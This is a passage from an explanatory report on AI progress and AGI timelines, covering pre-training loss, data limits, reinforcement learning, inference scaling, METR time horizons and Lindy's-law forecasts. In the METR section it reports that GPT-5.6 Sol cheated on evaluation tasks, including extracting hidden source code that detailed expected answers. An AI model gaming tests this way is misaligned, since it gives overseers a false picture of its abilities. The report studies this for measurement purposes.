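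Microsoft's figure also helps check whether OpenAI's newer models score well because they have partly memorized the test. The test uses OpenAI's own code, and some of that code, or something very like it, could have ended up in OpenAI's training data. Microsoft trained MAI-2 separately and used the test set with OpenAI's permission. According to Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, MAI-2's result of 0.819 is in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. That makes a leak inside OpenAI a less likely explanation for most of the improvement, at least down to that level. The check is not quite independent, though, because the two companies are close partners.

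Code is also a narrow test. OpenAI says that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models trained on. The same problem could affect recent comparisons to a lesser degree. If a developer raises the share of code in the training data, the model will predict code better even if it has learned nothing new about law or biology. Raschka mentions adjusting the amount of code as an example of the unglamorous work that may improve pre-training in the future. OpenAI chose this test because it relies on it most, but a second series of results on ordinary prose would show how much of the 2026 improvement is general.

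Mowshowitz is also concerned that the published figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 910, but its loss per token is now 0.96. An uncorrected change like this would hide real progress in 2024 and make the plateau look flatter than it was. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

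Suleyman suggests that companies should report bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

The number of bytes in a file doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so both models in the example would get the same score. Companies would still need to agree on the test data. PYMNTS, a trade publication, also reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. That is true, since a model can predict a common misconception well. It is a reason not to use perplexity as a measure of truthfulness, but it doesn't challenge the claim that the loss has fallen.

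The most serious doubt comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the costs of scaling. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Ord is concerned the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. That makes each value less precise, but it is less likely to create a trend by chance, because every model was tested on the same text and an unusually easy file would lower all their scores together. A bias that favoured newer models would be more of a problem. For example, if AI had written some of the test code, recent models might predict it more easily because it resembled their own output.

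### Whether lower loss still brings new abilities

Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in pre-training, and that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. His evidence is that the abilities in the table appeared one after another as the loss fell.

Mowshowitz replies that this is a correlation, and that everything about the models was improving at the same time. The years when the loss was flat support him. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many benchmarks grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, a change that roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. OpenAI's log-perplexity hardly changed for most of this faster period. Models can therefore become much more capable with almost no improvement in pre-training loss, so the loss can't be the only driver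 of progress.

A fairer test of Pachocki's view compares two models that differ mainly in pre-training. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o come close to this, since neither was a reasoning model, although their post-training wasn't identical. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. On the AIME problems, where GPT-4.5 did much worse than o3-mini, it still scored four times GPT-4o's 9.3%. Lower loss improved the model broadly, without producing any single striking new skill, but reasoning models offered a larger improvement for less money.

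Developers can combine better pre-training with RL, and RL can achieve more when it starts from a better base model. OpenAI's mathematics results came from a system that had both. Those results are consistent with Pachocki's account, but they can't separate the effect of the base model from the effect of everything added to it. To separate them, OpenAI would have to give an older base model the same post-training and test it on the same problems.

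Loss has a floor above zero, because a programmer may name a variable "total" or "sum" for no reason that anyone could predict. OpenAI doesn't know how much of the remaining 0.76 is unpredictable in this way. It expects progress on perplexity to slow as models approach the floor, while each small gain corresponds to a larger leap in intelligence. This may be because models already predict the easy tokens, such as brackets and common words, with near certainty. The remaining loss comes partly from tokens like the result of a long calculation, which are rare but hard to get right.

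Henighan and colleagues found something similar with images. They fine-tuned networks that had been trained to predict pixels so that they could classify pictures, and larger networks kept getting better at classification even after their pixel predictions had almost stopped improving. Still, OpenAI's expectation will be hard to test while the floor is unknown. If the loss stops falling in 2027, it could mean that the models are near the floor and about to become much more capable, or that pre-training has stalled, and only tests of what the models can do would show which.

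### How much text and compute are left

Developers don't seem about to run out of computing power. In August 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a developer could carry out a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, if someone would pay for it. They expected electricity and chip production to be the tightest constraints. By the DeepMind formula, 10,000 times the compute would cut the reducible loss to about a quarter.

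That assumes enough data. If Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens had been all the text in the world, then according to the formula even an infinitely large network could not have got its loss below 1.85. Ten times Chinchilla's weights and ten times its data would give 1.81.

The most widely used estimate of the supply comes from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. In 2024 they put the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure excludes low-quality text and already allows for training on good text several times. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if 2024 trends continued. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens were about an eighth of the central estimate. If developers increase weights and data in equal proportion, eight times the data would support about 70 times the compute, which would remove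 a little under half of the loss that scaling can still reduce. So text is scarce enough to matter within a few years, but there is room for roughly one more step as large as those between the rows in the worked example.

Training on the same text repeatedly stretches the supply. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured by how much in 2023, with models of up to 9 billion weights. If U is the amount of different text and R is the number of times the model sees it again after the first pass, then the training is worth about as much as training on this amount of fresh text:

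D′ = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

Four passes (R = 3) are equivalent to about 3.7 times the original amount of text, nearly as good as having four times as much. Sixteen passes are equivalent to only about 10.6 times the original amount, and no number of passes can exceed 16.4 times.

Better training methods can raise this limit. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how well a model could do with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of text. They penalized large weights about 30 times as strongly as usual, to keep each network from memorizing the text, and combined the predictions of several networks. The standard method would have needed about five times as much text to match their results. They then trained one smaller network to imitate the group, which kept most of the benefit. Leading models train on about 100,000 times as much text as this experiment used,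 so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain at that scale.

Developers also have models rewrite existing text. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, found that a model trained on ten different rewordings of factual text, once each, got 28.9% of SimpleQA questions right, compared with 23.8% for a model trained on the original ten times. Rewording adds no facts, but it seems to help a network learn the facts already in the text. But in 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models degrade when each generation trains mostly on the output of the last, because rare facts and phrasings disappear. Other researchers found that developers can largely prevent this by keeping the original human text and adding the generated text to it, as they normally would.

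How quickly text runs out also depends partly on the training task. In 2025, Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues compared ordinary next-token models with text diffusion models like LLaDA, training both on a fixed amount of text. The next-token models did better at first but stopped benefiting from repetition much sooner. The diffusion models could train on the same text about 100 times with almost as much benefit as from fresh text, and with enough compute they overtook the next-token models. Diffusion training hides a different set of words each time a sentence is repeated, so the model has new words to predict. These models were also small, but if the result holds for large ones, a developer with plenty of computers and no new text could keep improving its models by changing how they train, while still using transformers, gradient descent and human writing.

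## What has driven progress since 2024, and are the results still language models?

OpenAI's base models predicted text hardly any better in late 2025 than in early 2023, yet the products built on them could do far more. Most of that improvement came from two other uses of computing power: training models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and letting them compute for longer before answering. Both changes have led to arguments about whether the resulting systems are still LLMs.

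### Ninety times the time horizon on much the same base

A single benchmark can't track progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0% on a hard test, so the test can't tell them apart. Their solution, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, puts many benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that model m's score on benchmark b is

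score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Finding the values that best fit all the known scores makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided other models' scores link those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150.

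Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. A Russian trade-press article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

METR's time horizons are easier to interpret. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's successes:

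P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks. The model still fails many tasks shorter than its horizon, so the horizon is not how long it can work unattended.

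The first five values below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last two come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours (confidence interval 5 to 66) |
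| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to over 270 hours |

Lee adds that Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which puts GPT-5.2's at about six hours. That is 90 times GPT-4's horizon, but thezvi pointed out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in log-perplexity. Even if the estimate for GPT-5.2 is several times too high, better pre-training can't explain most of the increase.

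### What METR's longest horizons leave out

The latest horizons are much less certain than the early ones, and David Rein of METR calls the measurement "extremely noisy." In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated its estimates with a larger set of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) said its original tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the newer set were meant to take 16 hours or more. When a model solves nearly every task in the set, there are almost no failures to fit the curve to.

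The very wide range for GPT-5.6 Sol has another cause, which is cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats such attempts, and METR considers neither 11.3 nor 270 hours a reliable measure of what Sol can do.

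Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that they are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. He cites METR's own list of differences from ordinary jobs: software scores every task automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom limited, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. These differences more clearly affect how long the horizon is than how fast it grows. A model could be much worse at real projects than at METR's tasks and still be improving quickly at both.

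METR addressed some of these objections in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's report on the update. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at judgment than at coding. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful.

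According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents completed an estimated 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Task lengths are based on how long a person would take. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks should do far better than 46% on a three-hour task. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80% success, METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI sees internally. He thinks the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures are also imperfect, because its researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. But they reflect ordinary work more closely than METR's do, and agents improved a good deal in 2026 by either measure.

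### Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

The first of the two added uses of compute starts with a problem whose answer a program can check. In one common method, the model writes several solutions, for example 16, and the program scores each correct one 1 and each wrong one 0. If four are correct, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely, because each scored 0.75 above the average, and the tokens in the wrong ones somewhat less likely, because each scored 0.25 below it. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a reliable checker and problems that the model already solves occasionally.

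Developers quickly made this stage much larger. OpenAI said in April 2025 it had used about ten times as much training compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for o1's. Three months later, xAI said it had run Grok 4's reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training.

If RL on checkable answers drove progress, the gains should be largest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI looked for a speedup on several measures and found roughly this pattern, with the three that accelerated concentrated in programming and mathematics. A fourth, WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems without external tools, did not clearly accelerate. Epoch AI suggests that developers' RL had not focused on working without tools, but it also had too little early data to be sure of detecting a change. Newsroom America notes that RL is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or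 takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Checkability can't be the whole explanation. Software can usually test code for running and serving models, but OpenAI's agents succeeded in only 25% of tasks that involved writing such code for its models, compared with 79% for monitoring training runs. Perhaps the tests are slow and need many chips, or the code depends on a large system unfamiliar to the agents. Pre-training has also started to contribute to progress again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model of that name to combined work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't give the contribution of each.

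### More thinking per answer, and its price

When OpenAI introduced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against training compute, and the other against the compute used to answer. In both, the points rose in roughly a straight line.

Toby Ord, the philosopher who later questioned OpenAI's log-perplexity curve, explained why the lines are less impressive than they look in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute. A straight line on such a chart means

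score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

If b is 20 points, a model that scores 40% needs ten times the compute to reach 60% and a hundred times to reach 80%. Ord compares this with *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper that ran a model up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Those results also made a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 was better than this kind of brute force, but he couldn't confirm this from the charts.

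His reading of OpenAI's next chart shows how misleading the axis can be. In December 2024, o3 scored 76% and 88% on ARC-AGI-1, while the best o1 result on the chart was 32%. Despite appearing to show an enormous advance in three months, the chart didn't allow a direct comparison of the models, because no o1 run cost the same as an o3 run. The cheaper o3 run used more than ten times as much compute per task as the cheapest version of o1, and the 88% run used more than a thousand times as much. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the benchmark's public puzzles. The 88% run cost about $3,000 per task, while an untrained person would do the same task for $3.

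Ord then estimated how long it would take for o3's result to become affordable. Better algorithms were cutting the compute needed by a factor of about three a year, and compute itself was getting about 1.4 times cheaper, so the cost of a given result was falling about fourfold each year. A thousandfold reduction would take

log(1,000) / log(4) ≈ 5 years

So in his view OpenAI had given a glimpse of what would be affordable around 2030.

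Prices fell much faster than that. In 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per task. Developers had a strong reason to train for that test, so its price may have fallen faster than that of most intellectual work. Ord was still right that o3's score should be reported with its cost, but he overestimated by several years how long the cost would matter.

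Even on a logarithmic curve, where returns to spending diminish, scores can rise steadily as long as prices keep falling. If the price of compute for a given result falls by the same factor every year, a customer who spends a fixed amount gains the same number of points each year until the score nears the top of the test. With b at 20 points and a fourfold annual fall in price, the gain is 20 × log₁₀(4), or about 12 points a year. In November 2026, thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that on most of OpenAI's charts, its GPT-6.2 models reached a given score far more cheaply than rival models, though OpenAI chose which charts to publish.

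Ord's other point has held up better. He said that real progress would appear as a steeper line or a higher ceiling, and that on METR's tests of machine learning research, people had a steeper line than any model, meaning they gained more from extra time. METR has since turned this comparison into a measure called the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget.

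METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two were GPT-5.5, which sped up training by about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8, which sped it up by about 1.5%. All six models started from a version that people had already improved 77 times, so easy gains were scarce. Newer models may do better.

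Total spending can rise even when compute gets cheaper. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices, 62% more than in September. The top tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 worth a day.

### Many agents at once

A developer can also use more computing power on a problem by running many copies of a model on it. The 10,000 agents behind OpenAI's fluid result made this approach famous. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) and a follow-up post argue that adding agents brings rapidly diminishing returns.

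In the follow-up, Naam distinguishes several rates of return. On separate jobs, twice as many agents can do twice as much work. In other cases output grows as a power of the input:

output = inputᵏ

Doubling the output takes four times the input if k is 0.5, 32 times if k is 0.2, and 1,024 times if k is 0.1. Logarithmic returns are eventually worse than any of these, and some results flatten completely. He concludes that adding agents helps a great deal with speed but much less with solving harder problems, where the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse.

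His most striking figure comes from OpenAI, whose researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, which corresponds to a k of about 0.1. However, researchers also use agents to write code, read results and answer questions, and the supply of chips limits how many experiments they can run. The experiments may also have been better chosen. The figure is good evidence that token use greatly overstates research progress, but weaker evidence about how well agents work together.

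Adding agents will probably bring steeply diminishing returns on hard problems. Even if agents succeed or fail independently, when each is a tenth as likely to solve a problem, it takes about ten times as many to have the same chance that at least one succeeds. Copies of one model are not independent, and if they all overlook the same idea, adding more copies won't help. Agents can do better by dividing a problem into parts, but someone has to find a useful way to divide it. OpenAI's fluid result doesn't settle how much the number of agents matters, because there was no matching run with 100 agents.

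Other researchers assume much better returns. Naam reports that a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumes doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers, and that one by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes doubling research labour speeds up software progress about 2.6 times. In a post about limits on parallel research, Epoch AI says such forecasts also need to estimate how quickly technology improves people's ability to use more research effort at once, which the usual models leave out.

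The best evidence against Naam comes from a METR investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speedup to AI. If METR is right, AI assistance had become one of the main drivers of progress by late 2026.

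Outsiders can't check much of this. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* notes that the report relies on Anthropic's own index and unpublished data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, accepts the finding but says the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The result is also compatible with Naam's point about numbers, since one very capable assistant per researcher could produce a speedup even if thousands of agents working together added nothing.

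### Whether these systems are still LLMs

When a system with RL, a chain of thought and tools passes a test that LLMs had failed, a sceptic may say it is no longer a pure LLM, while a supporter may say the sceptic's prediction was wrong. The choices that define an LLM, listed at the start of the report, help to separate these claims.

| System | Core network predicts tokens of text | Pre-training on human text | RL on checkable tasks | Chain of thought | Help from a harness |
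|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, as first offered | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Yes, by winning at Go | No | Tree search |

The first two columns describe what most people mean by a language model, and those features haven't changed since GPT-3. OpenAI can publish log-perplexity figures for its recent base models only because these models still assign probabilities to tokens. So Astra and R1 are LLMs with additions, while AlphaGo Zero is a different kind of system.

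Chollet's guess that o3 searched through possible chains of thought is harder to test. The search would belong to the harness if a separate program compared many chains and chose among them. But if the model wrote a single chain in which it tried an idea, dropped it and tried another, the search would be ordinary next-token prediction. R1, at least, works in the second way, without an outside search program, and DeepSeek reported that it had tried tree search and given it up. Chollet's distinction between o3 and earlier GPT models is still useful, but it doesn't put the newer models outside the category of LLMs.

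Marcus argues instead that developers' need for new techniques, such as more computation per answer, shows he was right in 2022 that pure LLMs would not be enough. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected larger pre-training runs alone to produce AGI. But the techniques came from work on LLMs. By early March 2022, before his essay appeared, researchers had published papers on chain-of-thought prompting and on training GPT-3 with RL from human ratings. Developers extended both methods without replacing the network, its training task or its data. Even R1, which Marcus counts as partly neurosymbolic, kept all three.

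His claim that reasoning models brought improvements only in certain areas, such as coding and mathematics, is better supported. Epoch AI's results and METR's November update are both consistent with it.

The harness makes the label "language model" harder to defend, because it runs alongside the finished model. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* claims that much of the practical improvement between April and December 2025 came from the harnesses Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. One way to measure how much each contributes is to change the model and the harness separately. On ARC-AGI-3, keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves raised its score by about 31 percentage points, and a similar change raised Astra's by 37. Replacing Sol with Astra added about 55 points on the standard harness and 62 with the reasoning kept. The comparison is approximate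 because the two setups that kept the reasoning may not have been identical, but the model seems to have mattered more than the harness.

The contents of the harness also matter. Software that only saves a model's notes contains no information about the games, so the credit for solving them belongs to the model. A harness written for one game may contain much of the solution, and a high score on that game is then due more to the programmer than to the model.

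### Making a claim about LLMs testable

A prediction that LLMs will not be able to do a small firm's accounts by 2030 is testable only if the forecaster first says which changes would turn an LLM into something else. A reasonable definition would cover any system whose main network is pre-trained mostly to predict human text, whatever post-training or chain of thought it uses. The forecaster should also decide in advance whether harder cases count, such as text diffusion models and networks whose weights keep changing in use.

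The harness also needs a rule. The forecaster could allow any software on general sale and exclude anything written for the firm in the test. The rule should limit cost, since a system that does the accounts for $3,000 a day may pass the test but be useless to the firm. The forecaster also has to specify how often the system must succeed, who checks the work, how much human help it may have, and what happens if it cheats. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on how cheating was handled.

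Defining "language model" narrowly makes the prediction that LLMs will fall short of AGI more likely to be true but less informative. Hardly anyone expects a base model with no post-training, chain of thought or tools to reach AGI, so a forecaster would learn almost nothing about the date from its failure. Developers will add whatever works, so the prediction bears on when AGI arrives only if it covers the systems they could build by continuing to add to language models.

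## If language models fall short of AGI, how much later would it come?

Sceptics often conclude that AGI is far off because LLMs will not get there. This assumes that the missing discovery will take a long time. Scott Alexander questions that assumption in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asks how soon to expect one.

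### Estimating the wait from the last breakthrough

Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for predicting how long something will last when its age is almost all that anyone knows about it. If it is A years old, the probability that it ends within t more years is

P = t / (A + t)

The reasoning is that someone who comes across a thing at a random moment is equally likely to find it at any point in its life. If its age is A and its total lifetime is T, the fraction already over, A/T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The thing ends within t more years if T is less than A + t, which means A/T is greater than A/(A + t). The probability of that is 1 − A/(A + t), or t/(A + t).

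Here the "thing" is the period since the last great discovery, which ends when someone makes the next one. Setting P to 50% gives t = A, and setting it to 25% gives t = A/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an equally important discovery is nine years and the 25th percentile is three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median wait of 16 years and a 25th percentile of about five for a discovery as important as deep learning.

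He concludes that even people who think AGI needs such a discovery should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, which is about as soon as many believers in LLMs expect AGI. But the rule also gives a 25% chance that a successor to the transformer takes more than 27 years, and the same chance that a successor to deep learning takes more than 48. So the rule weakens the case for being sure that AGI is distant, without justifying confidence that it is close.

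Alexander also argues, without relying on the rule, that AI companies have little reason to bet on a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stalled, he thinks the companies would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, and progress would then continue from where it had stopped.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, another of his posts, gives an example that counts against this. Airspeed records rose through three or four generations of engines, each replacing one that had reached its limit. The last generation, ramjets, reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. AGI would be worth far more than a faster aircraft, so a lack of money is less likely to stop the search for a successor to language models. But the companies' existing proposals may not include one that works.

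### A forecast in three cases

Alexander's figures are waiting times for a discovery. Turning them into a forecast for AGI requires a weight for each possible route:

P(AGI by 2035) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Each w is the probability that a given route is the one AGI requires, and each p is the probability of reaching AGI by 2035 if it is. Suppose, for illustration, that LLMs and their additions have a 40% chance of being enough, and an 80% chance of reaching AGI by 2035 if they are. In the other two cases, suppose developers need two years to turn the discovery into AGI, so the discovery has to come within seven years of 2026 for AGI to arrive by 2035.

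| What AGI requires | Weight | Chance by 2035 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs and further additions to them | 0.40 | 80% | 32.0 points |
| A new design within deep learning | 0.45 | 7/(9 + 7) = 44% | 19.7 points |
| Something outside deep learning | 0.15 | 7/(16 + 7) = 30% | 4.6 points |
| Total | 1.00 | | about 56% |

On these numbers, the chance of AGI by 2035 is 80% if LLMs are enough and about 40% if they aren't. In the second case, the median date is about 2038, and there is a 25% chance that AGI has not arrived by 2060.

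Suppose someone becomes much more pessimistic about LLMs and cuts their weight from 0.40 to 0.10. The effect on the forecast depends on where the other 0.30 goes and how long a discovery outside deep learning would take. Alexander's figure for that case counts from 2010. Someone who thinks researchers went wrong by adopting neural networks in the 1950s might count from then, about 70 years ago, which lowers the chance of the discovery within seven years from 30% to 9%.

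| Weight on LLMs | Third case dated from 2010 | Third case dated from the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 56% | 53% |
| 0.10, with 0.30 moved to a new design within deep learning | 45% | 42% |
| 0.10, with 0.30 moved to something outside deep learning | 41% | 32% |

With the later starting date, it hardly matters whether the limits are in LLMs or in deep learning, because the two lower figures differ by only four points, compared with ten for the earlier date. So the distinction matters to a forecast only to the extent that the forecaster thinks a successor to deep learning is harder to find than a successor to the LLM.

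Doubts about deep learning aren't enough to justify the earlier date. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. A forecaster who agrees with Marcus that networks need a symbolic component may also expect a short wait, because engineers already know how to write symbolic programs and connect them to networks. The 70-year figure suits someone who thinks the missing method has little in common with anything researchers have built since the 1950s.

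### Whether the rule suits discoveries

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in *Nature* in 1993 and applied it to Broadway plays, the Berlin Wall and the survival of humanity. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that the usual derivation doesn't support such predictions. If someone picks a thing at a random moment without knowing its age, it has an even chance of being in the first half of its life. Once its age is known, the forecast depends on what people already knew about how long such things last. For example, a 60-year-old doesn't have an even chance of reaching 120.

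Caves would use the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale. One of his examples is the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917. In 1996, the rule gave them a 9/(79 + 9), or 10%, chance of winning by 2005. Assuming that each of 30 teams was equally likely to win each year gives 1 − (29/30)⁹, or 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. A single win proves little, but the second estimate was more sensible because it used relevant information that the rule leaves out.

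Alexander accepts this limit. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he recommends Lindy's Law only for "conditions of true ignorance" and says that understanding the process is better. His example is a geyser with a sign that gives the time since its last eruption. A passer-by who knows nothing else about geysers should think another eruption within the hour quite likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, but not if it was 100,000 years ago. The time since the transformer was introduced similarly gives some information about when the next breakthrough in AI will come, and nobody has a well-tested theory of when such breakthroughs occur.

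Which breakthrough to count from is less clear. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the chatbots of 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. If AGI needed only another advance the size of chain of thought, A would be 2 and the chance of finding it within seven years would be 78%. The gaps in his list shrink from 43 years (1967 to 2010) to seven, five and two, but this may not mean that discoveries are speeding up, because recent advances are easier to remember and the list leaves out the 1980s work that made it practical to train networks with several layers.

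Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, offers a more flexible method. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that it treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster first chooses how likely success seemed in the first year, and every later failure lowers the estimate. In the simplest version, if the first-year chance was 1/m and n years have passed without success, the chance of success within the next t years is

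P = t / (m + n + t − 1)

If m is 1, this is Alexander's rule. His rule is therefore equivalent to assuming, in 2017, that another discovery as important as the transformer was certain to arrive within a year. If a forecaster would have given that only a 1 in 20 chance, m is 20. With n at 9, the chance of a discovery in the next seven years then falls from 44% to 20%. If only this case changes and the weights stay the same, the forecast for 2035 falls from 56% to 46%.

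Davidson applied his method to AGI as a whole and estimated about an 8% chance that it would arrive by 2036. Other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out most of what people knew about progress in AI, so the low figure is a starting point to adjust, not an assessment of LLMs.

Other versions of Lindy's Law give shorter waits. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien civilizations might last, assumes that the average remaining lifetime is proportional to age. If the average equals the age, the formula becomes

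P = 1 − (A / (A + t))²

The median wait for a successor to the transformer is then 3.7 years instead of nine, because a few very long waits pull up the average. This version would raise the forecast for 2035 to about 71%. With the same weights, three reasonable-looking formulas give 46%, 56% and 71%. That spread is wider than the drop in the forecast from taking 0.30 of the weight away from LLMs.

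### The case for a long delay

The calculation also assumes that one discovery is enough. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski's opponent in the debate on short timelines, thinks that a very capable mind needs many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them by trying a huge variety of designs over a very long time, testing each by how well a mind could develop from it over a lifetime of experience. He says that human researchers have few such ideas, and that the ones they have "aren't that impressive". He doesn't think the performance of LLMs is strong evidence that they have what such a mind needs, because they do poorly on truly novel tasks and need so much data.

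If AGI needs two independent discoveries, each with a 44% chance of arriving within seven years, the chance of getting both in time is 19%. With three, it is 8%. If the second case requires two discoveries, the forecast for 2035 falls from 56% to 45%. For the forecaster who gave LLMs a weight of only 0.10 and moved the rest to new designs within deep learning, it falls from 45% to 27%. The figures for multiple discoveries would be somewhat higher if whatever sped up one discovery also helped with the others. The possible need for several discoveries is still the strongest case for a long delay, because someone can accept everything Alexander says about the next breakthrough and still expect AGI to need several more.

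Mateusz Bagiński, who attended the live debate, added a related objection. An optimist can suggest a way around each shortcoming of LLMs that a critic names, but there will probably be others that nobody has noticed. He compared this to whack-a-mole. Someone who expects AGI soon would then need a general understanding of intelligence, not just a list of fixes.

Demski replied that a failed experiment takes time and money, but researchers can keep trying until something works. He pointed out that companies had already changed course twice when a method was reaching its limits, first by adding training on human ratings and then by adding RL on checkable problems. He added that researchers wouldn't have to fix every fault themselves if LLMs became good enough at AI research to take over the job.

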